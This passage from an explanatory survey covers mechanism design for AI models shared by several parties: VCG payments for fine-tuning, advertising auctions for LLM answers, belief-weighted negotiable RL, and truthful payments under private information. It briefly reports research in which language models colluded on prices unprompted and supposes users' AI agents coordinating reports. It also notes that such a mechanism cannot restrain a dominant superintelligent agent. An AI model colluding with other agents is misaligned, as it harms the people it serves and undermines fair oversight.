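by misreporting its preferences. A group of five with errors of up to 0.02 could gain at most 0.2. This matches the general bound for approximate VCG, $\varepsilon + 2\delta$, with a perfect search and an error of $\delta = w_i\epsilon$ in the group's total value.

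Both conditions are hard to meet. Reward models are most reliable on text like their training data, but training the language model pushes it towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. An error bound that holds on typical answers may not hold on those. Real training also stops short of the best possible model, so $\varepsilon$ isn't zero.

Calculating the payments also takes a lot of compute. To find $\pi^{-i}$, the provider has to train a model without group $i$, so $n$ groups require $n$ extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can search for $\pi^{-i}$ among the intermediate versions it saved while training the main model. This requires no extra training, but group $i$'s report influenced those versions, so the group has some control over its own price, and truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed to be exactly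 optimal. Alternatively, the provider can train without group $i$ and stop early. The group then can't control its price, but the price may be negative, in which case the provider pays the group.

### What the experiments test

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, the groups cared about different qualities of summaries. A group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's preferences from its own. Both lies produced a model the lying group liked better, but the payment exceeded the gain in every case.

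A further simulation used scores from another paper for models trained to be helpful, harmless or funny. Three groups, with 4, 5 and 3 members, each cared about one of these qualities. The table shows the results when the first group overstates its size.

| Reported size | Group's value | Payment | Group ends with | Total for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
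| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the group triples its size, it gets everything it could want and the others get nothing. Without payments, it would gain 2.95 and the total would fall by 2.94.

In a third simulation, with five groups and ten possible answers, one group raised its reward for its favourite answer and lowered it for its least favourite by the same amount. Doubling this amount from 0.001 to 0.002 roughly doubled the value the group gained from the lie, but quadrupled its loss after payment. A group therefore loses almost nothing by telling a small lie under these payments, although such a lie also does almost no harm.

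These experiments show how tempting lying can be, but they are a weak test of the mechanism. To save computing, the provider in the Llama experiments picked the best model from a fixed list, and with a fixed list, the math of VCG payments guarantees that truthful reporting is each group's best strategy. The list consisted of blends of models, each of which Sun and colleagues had trained on one reward model. A real provider would have to train those models on the groups' reports, so a group could influence the list by lying. The experiments didn't test this.

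### Sampling answers instead of training

Advertising is a harder setting, because the parties change with every question and nobody can retrain a model each time. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes a mechanism called MOSAIC for advertisers that want a chatbot's answer to favour them. In the paper's example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and one of the two advertisers sells lessons while the other sells instruments.

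The objective has the same form as before. The platform adds up the advertisers' rewards and subtracts a penalty, with weight $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$, for drifting from a reference model that serves the user. MOSAIC approximates the best model in three steps:

1. A language model writes $M$ candidate answers.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate, either directly or through the probabilities that its own language model gives them.
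3. The platform draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)} \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau} \sum_i r_i(y)\Big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates. The reference model would almost never mention a particular brand, so the platform gives $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ a prompt that names the advertisers and what they sell. The fraction corrects for the difference between the two models. If $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is fifty times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write some answer, the fraction divides that answer's weight by fifty.

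Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because its proof of truthfulness requires finding the best of all possible answers, which no platform can do. They use a more general construction of truthful payments from the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, and prove that honesty is optimal in expectation for any set of candidate answers, however few. Without an adjustment, every advertiser would get the same utility, apart from a constant, so even a company selling private internet connections would have a reason to join an auction about music lessons. They therefore subtract what an advertiser with no interest in any of the candidates would have received.

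The result is VCG applied to a shorter list of answers. The formula in step 3 gives the exact best lottery over the $M$ candidates under a KL penalty, and the adjusted payment equals the loss that an advertiser causes to the others and to the penalty term. If the reference model had written the answers X, Y and Z, and $\tau$ were 2, MOSAIC would charge A the same 2.7 as in the first table of this section. The mechanism stays truthful because the platform optimizes exactly over a limited list, which is the reason Nisan and Ronen gave.

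The guarantee requires the list to be out of the advertisers' control, but each advertiser supplies the description that goes into the prompt. An advertiser that is honest about its rewards can still gain by wording its description well. Soumalias and colleagues say that descriptions should be factual and easy to check, and compare them to the text that companies optimise for search engines.

An advertiser may also dislike every candidate answer. Soumalias and colleagues conclude that no truthful scheme of this kind can guarantee everyone a positive utility, because a company may lose from an answer that praises its rival. But if the advertiser stays out, the platform still chooses an answer without it. If the candidates are the same either way, the usual VCG argument shows that an honest advertiser never does worse by taking part than by staying out.

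### How close sampling gets to the best model

As $M$ grows, MOSAIC's answers approach those of the ideal model, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. But the proven bound on the number of candidates also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and the number of possible text answers is enormous. Evidence that MOSAIC works with a practical number of candidates therefore has to come from experiments.

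Soumalias and colleagues ran 50 questions 25 times each, using a chat version of Llama-2 7B and two fictitious advertisers per question. With twenty candidate answers from the prompted model, the results came close to the researchers' estimate of how well the ideal model would do. Four candidates from the prompted model beat twenty from the reference model, which mostly ignored the brands. Generating twenty candidates took 60.5 seconds on one graphics processor, about five times as long as a single answer, though a platform can generate them in parallel. Twenty candidates were still enough with five or ten advertisers.

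The payment adjustment raised the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its final utility from 0.4 to 0.8. The platform also collected much of the value it created. These amounts don't translate directly into pounds, because a language model's probabilities don't measure how much a company would pay to change them. The experiment defined an advertiser's reward as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the advertiser's model and its probability under the reference model, and assumed that a unit of reward was worth the same to every advertiser.

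The user neither reports nor pays, and only the drift penalty protects the user's interest. MOSAIC's answers were worse for the user than the reference model's own, as measured by their probability under the reference model. A larger $\tau$ would narrow the gap, but the platform chooses $\tau$ and also collects the revenue.

### Bidding for every token

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier scheme, the token auction, that doesn't ask anyone for utilities. Each party submits a single number as its bid and has its own language model, which gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in the text. The auction blends the models' probabilities according to the bids, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

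Dütting and colleagues make minimal assumptions about what the parties want. They show that some natural requirements on incentives imply that the blending rule must be monotone, meaning roughly that a higher bid moves the output closer to the bidder's own model. They also show that any monotone rule allows payments like those in a second-price auction. They demonstrate several blending rules by giving one language model different prompts to represent the parties.

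Suppose the rule averages the models' probabilities, weighted by bids. A's model gives the word "beach" a probability of 80%, B's gives it 20%, and they bid 3 and 1, so the blend gives it 65%. If A could replace her model with one that gives "beach" 100%, the blend would give it exactly the 80% she wants, without a higher bid. The auction relies on the assumption that nobody does this. Soumalias and colleagues make this criticism and add that an advertiser may buy a long run of tokens leading up to its brand name and then lose the auction for the name itself. Spending also rises with the length of the answer.

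In return, the token auction takes little compute. For a 200-token answer and two parties, it runs a language model 400 times. By Soumalias and colleagues' formula, MOSAIC with twenty candidates needs 4,060 runs. The token auction also avoids having to compare the parties' utilities, but it isn't guaranteed to maximise their sum, because it doesn't elicit them.

Most later schemes no longer work token by token. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), advertisers bid for a place in each segment of an answer, so none of them risks losing its brand name halfway through a sentence. The auction is designed to maximize revenue while keeping bidding truthful and ensuring that no advertiser loses by taking part. *LERA* (2026) is closer to an ordinary advertising auction. A first stage selects candidate advertisers, then a language model ranks them, and at most one wins.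 The winner pays the smallest bid that would have got it through both stages. *LLM-Auction* (2025) goes back to training, but trains a single model that takes the bids as input, so the platform doesn't have to retrain it for every set of advertisers. The training keeps a KL penalty to preserve answer quality.

### Raters who pay and raters who earn

In ordinary RLHF, the judgements come from raters rather than from companies with their own reward models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* considers two ways to handle disagreement among raters. One is to learn several reward models, for example by sorting raters into clusters. Each model then fits its own raters better but has fewer judgements to learn from. The other is to keep one model and aggregate the raters' preferences. In the version with payments, raters give their opinions as probabilities,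 such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another, and an aggregation rule combines them to maximise a measure of welfare. A VCG-style charge makes it optimal for raters to report their opinions honestly.

Developers normally pay raters, but they can still use VCG by deducting the charge from a fixed wage. A wage of £20 minus a VCG charge gives the same incentives as the charge alone, because the rater's answers don't affect the £20. The harder problem is that VCG motivates only people who care how the model turns out, so a hired worker who will never use the model loses nothing by answering at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive as well as strategic, and points to older methods such as the Bayesian truth serum, which use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer.

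Other schemes reward raters with influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform collects judgements from workers over many rounds and changes how much weight each worker gets. The paper defines a mechanism as truthful if honesty brings a worker more influence or payment over the whole period than lying does, and as efficient if the platform's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier such scheme by Hao and Duan is designed to identify the most accurate rater and adjust the weights accordingly. That makes sense if some answers are better than others. But if A and C simply want different holidays, neither is more accurate, and giving one more weight treats a conflict of interests as a factual question.

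The table compares the four main schemes.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Goal | Charge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Groups sharing a model, such as hospitals | A reward model and a group size | Weighted sum of rewards minus drift | Loss to other groups and extra drift | Honesty is optimal; with noise, lies gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Advertisers | Rewards for sampled answers | Sum of rewards minus drift | The same loss, over the sampled answers | Honesty is optimal for any sample; output approaches the ideal model |
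| Dütting and colleagues | Parties with their own language models, such as advertisers | One bid, plus token probabilities taken as honest | A blend that follows the bids | Second-price style | Any monotone blending rule allows such payments |
| *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* | Human raters | Opinions as probabilities | A measure of raters' welfare | VCG-style payment | Honest opinions are optimal |

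### From companies to the public

Only the last of these schemes was designed for individuals. A hospital can hire someone to build a reward model and check an invoice, but an ordinary user can at most compare some answers, so the provider has to estimate the rest of the user's preferences. The provider could group users, but Sun and colleagues assume that all members of a group want the same thing. If they don't, someone has to combine their wishes first, and the members have the same reasons to exaggerate to their representative.

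Fake accounts are a more serious problem. VCG charges each participant for the difference they make alone, so a person who appears twice can avoid most of the charge. Suppose A opens two accounts in the holiday model and claims through each that X is worth 20 to her and the other options are worth nothing. The model now recommends X almost every time. If either account disappeared, the model would still recommend X about 99% of the time. Together the accounts pay about 0.05 for something worth 10 to A, whereas she paid 2.7 for something worth 4.9 when she was honest. A provider that deals with five hospitals knows who they are, but a chatbot with millions of users would need to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

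Real people can also work together, and they may let software report for them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes research in which language models set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. If users' AI agents also learned to coordinate their reports, the agents could do what A does with her two accounts.

The number of people affects the cost of computing payments very differently in the two main schemes. With a million users, the method of Sun and colleagues would require a million extra training runs, unless the provider used a shortcut. Over a list of sampled answers, each payment is a short calculation, although the provider still needs an estimate of every user's reward for every answer. When one person has little effect on the model, the payment under a KL penalty is approximately

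$$p_i \approx \frac{\text{variance of } i\text{'s value across the model's answers}}{2\lambda}.$$

A user's net benefit from having a say is about the same size as her payment. If the standard deviation of her values is £100 and $\lambda$ is £100,000, each is about 5p. Charges this small are easy to afford, though willingness to pay still sets each person's weight in the sum.

A provider might let a neural network learn who gets what and who pays, instead of calculating this explicitly. *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auctions that work this way. Designers train the network to keep regret low, where regret is the most a bidder could have gained by lying. This can produce good auctions where no formula exists, but An and Du warn that such soft constraints may fail without anyone noticing. The gains from a failure would go to the few bidders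 who look for one, such as companies that bid every day, because most members of the public have neither the data nor the motive to find it.

Finally, a public model affects people who never report anything. Advertisers' rewards don't include the interests of a user who gets a worse answer, and hospitals' reward models include patients' interests only as far as the hospitals care about them. In all the schemes with a drift penalty, these people are represented by the base model and by $\lambda$ or $\tau$. VCG makes the participants pay for moving the model away from the base model, but the provider decides how heavily to penalize that movement, and the payments give only the participants, not the provider, a reason to be honest.

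## Decisions over time, differing beliefs and private information

After training a model, a provider can calculate every group's payment once and bill them. An assistant that A and B share for ten years makes thousands of decisions, each of which affects the options available later. It also observes whether A's or B's beliefs about the world were right. A or B may also know something that matters to the other, for example when only B has read the weather forecast.

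### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The weights in Harsanyi's weighted sum stay fixed only if the principals agree on how likely things are. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) analyzed the case where they disagree. The principals choose a plan for the AI before it starts, and the plan may depend on what the AI later observes. Each principal judges plans by their own beliefs. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better in one principal's judgment without being worse in another's.

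Write $o$ for everything the AI has observed so far, and $P_i(o)$ for the probability that person $i$'s original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the AI did. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must always choose the action $x$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(o)\, E_i[v_i \mid o, x],$$

where $E_i$ is an expectation under $i$'s own beliefs, updated on $o$. Person $i$ starts with weight $w_i$, and the weight then changes in proportion to how well $i$ predicted events.

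The proof uses the fact that the AI may randomise between plans, so every Pareto-optimal plan maximises $\sum_i w_i E_i[v_i]$ for some starting weights $w_i$. Each person $i$'s expectation is an average over the AI's possible observations, weighted by the probability $P_i(o)$ that $i$ assigns to each observation $o$. The AI's actions after seeing $o$ affect only the terms for $o$, where $i$'s utility has weight $w_i P_i(o)$.

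Suppose A and B start with equal weights, A thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and B thinks there is a 10% chance. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 9. By their own beliefs, each will on average hold 82% of the total weight tomorrow, up from 50% today.

Critch and Russell use a cake to show how both can gain. A and B each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. A is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and B is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to A when it is red and to B when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It splits the cake unless one person's weight is more than twice the other's, in which case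 that person gets all of it.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule. They explain that the agent acts as if one principal had the correct view of the world and the correct utility function, but it didn't know which principal. The starting weights are its initial probabilities, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. The mathematics is the same as for learning, but A's good forecast is not evidence that her wishes matter more.

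### Would people accept the bet?

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, hoped that plans like these would make two nations more willing to share a powerful AI than to race to build their own. Both nations would sign because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the split produces 40, whatever the cake's colour, so anyone with a single set of beliefs who cared equally about A and B would split the cake.

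The rule also lets a forecast about one thing decide something unrelated. For example, if only A and B are choosing among the three holidays in the first section, an AI that weights them equally books Y, which scores 11 to X's 10. After a rainy day it weights A's values by 9 and B's by 1, and books X by 90 to 59, although the rain had nothing to do with the holiday. By B's own beliefs, this plan has an expected value to B of 4.5, less than the 5 B would get if the AI booked Y whatever the weather. Shifting the weights is necessary for Pareto-optimality given the starting weights, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone prefers the result to some simpler plan.

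Over many years, even a mild disagreement becomes decisive. Suppose A puts the chance of rain at 60% every day and B at 40%, and it rains on 60 of the first 100 days. A's weight is then $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times B's. Someone who gave zero probability to an event that happens loses all influence permanently.

One reviewer, in the published NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), doubted that people would agree to the rule or feel good about it, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Critch and Russell themselves note that the scheme works only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the AI has settled the bets. Two nations are unlikely to remain willing, because the one that lost would have a strong reason to take back control of the AI if it still could.

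A milder remedy is to reduce the disagreement first. Critch and Russell assume that A and B know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own, but they suggest that future systems might help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for changes in the weights. Sharing information would probably resolve much everyday disagreement, where one person knows something that the other doesn't.

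### Lying about beliefs

The cake example shows that people can still gain by lying about their beliefs under this rule. Another NIPS reviewer thought that the rule removes the problem of cheating, because people gain influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose B is honest and A claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1 and A still gets the whole cake. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which isn't lopsided enough for B to get everything, so the robot splits the cake. By her true beliefs, A now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. B expects 18.

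| | B is honest | B claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 27, B 27 | A 18, B 29 |
| A claims 50% | A 29, B 18 | A 20, B 20 |

Each of them does better by making the false claim, whatever the other does, but if both make it, they lose all the gains from the bet. A person gains by pretending to agree with the other side, just as a gambler can get better odds by hiding a strong opinion.

VCG payments would remove this incentive. A in effect reports how much each plan is worth to her, which depends only on her own tastes and beliefs, so the usual proof applies. Without A, B would get the whole cake, worth 30. If A is honest, B expects 27, so A pays 3 and ends with 24. If A claims 50%, B expects 18, so A pays 12 and ends with 17. But the proof assumes quasilinear utility, and two people with quasilinear utility who disagree about the weather would want to bet unlimited sums on it, which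 real people wouldn't. The proof also assumes that A can state her beliefs precisely, which the first reviewer doubted.

### Charging for effects on the future

Applying VCG separately to each decision can go wrong even when everyone agrees about the world. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes a factory that can make one unit of a product today and one tomorrow, and then runs out of material. Nobody can store the product. A values a unit at 100, B at 80 and C at 60. Nobody wants more than one, and C arrives tomorrow. The best plan gives the units to A and B.

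Suppose the factory runs a separate VCG auction each day and everyone bids their value. A beats B today and pays 80, for a net gain of 20. She would do better to bid nothing today. B would then take the first unit, and tomorrow A would only have to outbid C, paying 60 for a net gain of 40. The charge of 80 was wrong because when A takes the first unit, B can still have the second, and C goes without.

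Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism, from 2010, corrects this. Let $W_{-i}(s)$ be the most that the others could expect in total, from situation $s$ onwards, if $i$ were gone from then on. In each period $t$ the mechanism picks the action $x_t$ that is best for everybody's present and future welfare, and charges person $i$

$$p_{i,t} = W_{-i}(s_t) - \Big[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x_t) + \delta\, E\big[W_{-i}(s_{t+1})\big]\Big],$$

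where $\delta$ discounts the future. The first term is what the others could have had if $i$ had left before the decision. The bracket is what they can have if $i$ leaves just after it. The difference is the lasting damage that $i$'s presence did to them in this one period.

In the factory, with no discounting, B and C could have had 80 + 60 = 140 without A. Once A takes the first unit, they can have only 80, so she pays the difference, 60. B pays 60 for the second unit, because C would otherwise have got it. A would also pay 60 if she waited and took the second unit, so she no longer has a reason to hide her interest.

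The guarantee is a little weaker than for a single decision. Honesty is best for each person at every stage, provided the others are honest too. A dishonest B could make next year's reports depend on what A reports this year, and A might then gain by misleading B. Like ordinary VCG, the mechanism assumes people's values are private.

The term $W_{-i}$ is the hardest for a shared AI to compute. To charge A this morning, the AI has to plan the whole future as if she had left, and predict what C will want before C can report anything. Small errors also accumulate, so a forecast that is off by one unit a year may be off by ten over ten years. The possible gain from lying grows with the total error.

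Ng and colleagues describe a VCG-style mechanism for an AI that doesn't know in advance how its actions will change the situation. The AI first explores, partly to learn what would happen if any one person were missing. It then acts in repeated episodes and charges people at the end of each. For environments with a suitable linear structure, its total shortfall over $T$ episodes grows like $T^{2/3}$, the same rate that Kandasamy and colleagues found for repeated choices without lasting effects.

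### A market among many agents

The main proposal in *The Problem of Social Cost* involves many AI agents, each with its own rewards, rather than one AI that serves many people. A VCG mechanism mediates between the agents and their environment. At every step, each agent submits a value for every possible joint action, and the mechanism chooses one and charges the agents in the usual way. The agents can have different planning horizons and learning methods, and the environment may depend on its entire history.

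An agent's value for a single action now has to include the action's consequences. Ng and colleagues define the correct value as the reward the agent expects from the action and everything after it, minus the charges it expects to pay in later steps. They prove that an agent which knows the environment does best by submitting this value if the others do the same. In the factory, the resulting charges are the same as in the dynamic pivot mechanism. In general they can differ, because Ng and colleagues count future charges as a loss when choosing the joint action, while the dynamic pivot mechanism treats them only as transfers.

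Ng and colleagues use an example to show how much the agents need to coordinate. Two agents are outside a narrow tunnel with treasure at the far end, which one values at 100 and the other at 90. If both submit those numbers, the first goes in and pays 90. But suppose the first agent works out that it would pay 90 and so submits only 10, while the second doesn't think about payments and submits 90. The second agent then goes in, pays 10 and gains 80, even though the first values the treasure more. Ng and colleagues describe the knowledge their theorem requires as extreme, and warn that honesty may be harder to secure when agents have to learn their values.

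One example applies the idea to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter into them. In this version, each further paperclip brings the AI less reward and does more harm to everyone else. Eventually the others value stopping production more than the AI values continuing, and the mechanism stops it. For example, if the next batch is worth 50 to the AI but would do 10 worth of harm to each of eight people, production ends because the total harm is 80.

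The outcome depends on the size of the AI's rewards. If they were ten times as large, the same batch would be worth 500 to it. The mechanism would let it continue and charge it 80, and VCG doesn't pass that money on to the eight people. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs participants who are fairly evenly matched, and that the mechanism can't restrain a single superintelligent agent whose welfare outweighs everybody else's. The AI's rewards also don't diminish in the original thought experiment, which is why it never stops. And the proof that agents do at least as well by taking part assumes that nobody places a negative value on any joint action, but people who live next to an expanding paperclip factory would.

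A deeper difference is that an assistant serving A, B and C carries out the chosen action itself, while in the market of agents somebody has to make the paperclip AI accept the mechanism's decision and pay. An AI that could be made to do so would already be under control in the respect that matters most. The two arrangements are more alike if each agent represents one person, because the VCG mechanism would then take the role of the shared AI. Ng and colleagues mention that such an agent could learn its owner's preferences through human feedback.

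### When B knows what A would enjoy

In the cake example, A wouldn't change her mind on hearing what B believes, but people often would. Suppose A and B are spending a day out together, and only B has seen a reliable weather forecast.

| | Beach in the sun | Beach in the rain | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 6 |

B surfs and doesn't mind rain. The forecast is for rain, so the AI should choose the museum. But if B reports a forecast of sun, the AI expects A to enjoy the beach and books it. It charges B nothing, because A appears to lose nothing. B ends with 5 instead of 2, and A gets wet. The proof of truthfulness fails here because it requires the others' total to be out of B's control, but the AI has to use B's report to estimate A's value.

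Adjusting the prices doesn't help. As in ordinary VCG, the price B faces for each outcome can depend only on A's report, and A knows nothing about the weather. Suppose the AI is also unsure whether B prefers the beach to the museum by 3, as in the table, or by 3.5. If it will rain and the gap is 3.5, the museum is still better for the group, so the beach must cost B at least 3.5 more than the museum. If it will be sunny and the gap is 3, the beach is better for the group, so it must cost B at most 3 more, and no price can meet both conditions.

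Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, that when people have private information about both their preferences and the world, payments that depend only on reports can't always secure the best choice, even in cases that look favourable. The problem matters less when many people hold the same information. If a hundred people had seen the forecast, B's report would hardly change the AI's estimate.

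### Paying after the results are in

Bergemann and colleagues propose choosing the outcome from the reports but waiting to set the payments until there is some evidence about what was true. The AI applies the VCG formula to the observed weather instead of the reported weather. If B lies, they go to the beach and it rains. A gets 0 but could have had 4 from the museum, so B pays 4 and ends with 1. If B is honest, they go to the museum, B pays nothing and ends with 2.

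This works even if B is uncertain about the weather. When B decides what to report, B expects a charge equal to A's expected loss given everything B knows, so B's interests again match the group's. Honesty is then best for each person if the others are honest, and nobody would regret being honest after learning what the others knew. Unlike in ordinary VCG, this depends on the others' honesty, because their false reports can lead the AI to the wrong choice.

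Bergemann and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes the guarantee exact. The first is that the AI eventually observes the truth. The second is that its evidence has errors that average out to zero and everyone's utility is a linear function of the thing measured. If each extra degree adds the same amount to A's enjoyment of the beach, a thermometer with such errors does no harm. But suppose she gets 10 from the beach at 20 degrees or more and nothing below that. If the temperature is 21 and the thermometer is equally likely to show 19 or 23, the AI will on average put her value at 5 instead of 10. B's payments will then be wrong, sometimes by enough to make a lie worthwhile.

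For other kinds of utility, the guarantee is approximate. If the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, and people's utilities are reasonably well behaved, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks to zero at essentially the same rate as the estimate's error.

Claudio Mezzetti's earlier scheme, from 2004, asks people after the decision how much they benefited from it. A's answer affects only what B pays, so she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to be accurate and may not know the answer. Using independent data avoids asking people a second time, but the data must arrive while people can still pay. A weekend's weather is known by Sunday evening, but the effects of a decision about a child's schooling may take twenty years to appear.

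### Companies that know what users want

Search advertising illustrates when the data are good enough. Advertisers know what a click is worth to them and may also know how often users will click. If the click rate is the same whichever advertiser appears, the observed clicks are an unbiased measure of it. Bergemann and colleagues show that charging per click then leads advertisers to report both truthfully. This fails if each advertiser has its own click rate, because the winner should pay the value a rival would have gained from the space. That value depends on how many clicks the rival's advertisement would have attracted, which nobody observes.

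They extend the method to language models. As in the schemes of Sun and Soumalias and their colleagues, a platform maximises several companies' total reward minus a drift penalty, but here the companies also supply information. A hotel chain that wants the model to recommend its hotels may also know which resorts families enjoy in August, and other companies' rewards can depend on that. The platform uses the companies' reports to set the probability of each answer. It sets the payments after observing what users click on, what they ask next and how long they stay. Each company's charge includes its effect on the drift penalty, and the basic method's guarantees still hold.

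Calculating what the other companies lost is hard because users react only to the answer they received, so the platform has to infer how the same users would have reacted to answers they never saw. That inference is reasonable if all the companies need to know the same fact, such as whether a user wants a quiet holiday, but much less so if each answer would have drawn a different kind of response. A company that can generate fake clicks can also influence the data, and therefore what it pays. Time spent reading an answer is weak evidence that the answer was good for the reader, who may have stayed because it was confusing.

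## What people would pay with

For a VCG charge to work, the AI must be able to take away something the person values, and losing each unit of it must reduce that person's utility by the same amount. The examples so far have subtracted the charge from the value of the outcome. Money is the obvious choice, but some people have more of it than others, and somebody has to receive what the AI collects.

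### Money and wealth

Suppose a person with wealth $W$ gets a benefit $b$ from some outcome and values money by the logarithm of the amount they own, so that losing a tenth of it hurts equally at every level of wealth. The most they would pay, $m$, satisfies

$$b + \ln(W - m) = \ln W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = W\,(1 - e^{-b}).$$

If $b$ is 0.01, someone with £10,000 would pay £99.50 and someone with £1 million would pay £9,950. Both get the same benefit, but VCG gives the millionaire more weight than 99 people with £10,000 combined. A designer could divide each person's bids by their wealth, which is one way of choosing the weights in an affine maximiser. The AI would then have to learn each person's wealth from someone else, because people could get more weight and lower charges by understating it.

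Wealth effects also make lying worthwhile, because paying a charge changes what the next pound is worth to a person. Suppose A has 20 units of money and logarithmic utility, and would pay up to 14 for X or 9 for Y rather than go to Z for free. B and C have the same values as before, so her prices are still 11 for X and 5 for Y. If she reports honestly, the totals are 15, 16 and 12, and the AI books Y. But she would rather buy X. She is indifferent between X with 6 units left and Y with 11 left. At her prices she would have 9 left with X, which is 1.5 times 6, or 15 left with Y, which is about 1.36 times 11, and with logarithmic utility she prefers the larger ratio. So she claims that X is worth 16 and gets it.

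This temptation is tiny when charges are small. With logarithmic utility, the extra amount a person would pay for X over Y is proportional to their remaining wealth, so a 5p charge lowers it by 0.0005% for someone with £10,000. An AI that charges a million users a few pence each can therefore treat their utility as quasilinear, but smaller charges don't reduce the millionaire's extra weight.

### Which truthful rules are left

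Ma, Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, asked what a designer can do if payments may hurt people in any way at all. A person's utility for each outcome must fall continuously as their payment rises, but can otherwise have any shape. With two people and at least three outcomes, they prove that only a dictatorship meets four conditions:

- An honest report is always best.
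- The AI never pays anybody.
- The AI uses no lotteries, except to break ties.
- If both people like the same outcome best when it is free, the AI picks it and charges nothing.

VCG meets all four when utility is quasilinear.

The first step of the proof supposes that A ranks the holidays X, Y, Z, and that her report gives B a positive price for Y and a finite price for Z. B ranks them Y, Z, X, but hates paying for Y and hardly minds paying for Z, so at these prices B would take Z. Y must be free for A, because the fourth condition would have given it to her for nothing if she had also named it as her favourite, and her price can't depend on her own report. A therefore wants X or Y, but never Z. A truthful rule must choose a holiday that is best for both people at the prices they face, and here there isn't one. So A's report must either make her second choice free for B or make everything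 she ranks below it unavailable to B at any price. The rest of the proof shows that one of the two people must get every favourite free.

The same three researchers extended the result to any number of people in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*. They call a utility function parallel if the extra amount a person would pay for X over Y stays the same however much Y costs. A's logarithmic utility isn't parallel. Suppose people may have any willingness to pay, and all but one of them might also have some non-parallel utility function. If a truthful rule uses no lotteries, can reach every outcome, pays nobody and never leaves an honest person worse off than with their least favourite outcome for free, it must let one fixed person choose from a fixed price list. In another version, payments reduce a person's utility at one of two rates, depending on the outcome. Only dictatorship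 is then possible, even if the rates are almost equal, the designer knows them, and the rule may pay people or leave them worse off.

These theorems concern exact truthfulness, so they don't show that a slight departure from quasilinear utility makes large lies profitable, and the pence in A's example suggest it doesn't. Ma and colleagues recommend looking for weaker guarantees because they expect most realistic utilities to fall outside the parallel class.

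### A city budget

A designer who already knows how payments hurt people is in a better position. Wagner and Meir (2023), in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, consider residents who jointly decide how much tax each of them will pay and how to divide the money among services such as schools and parks. Each resident reports a favourite budget, and sometimes answers a few follow-up questions. The utility of resident $i$ is

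$$v_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\theta_j(X_j) - \alpha_{if}\, f(t),$$

where $X_j$ is the spending on service $j$ and $t$ is the tax per person. The functions $\theta_j$ and $f$ are the same for everybody, and the designer has to specify them. Residents differ only in the numbers $\alpha$, and each resident's numbers for the services add up to 1. Because the favourite budget includes a tax, it reveals how much the resident minds paying compared with how much they value services.

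The mechanism picks the budget with the highest total utility. It works out the usual VCG charge $p_i$ in units of utility, then converts it into an extra payment in money:

$$P_i = f^{-1}\!\Big(f(t) + \frac{p_i}{\alpha_{if}}\Big) - t.$$

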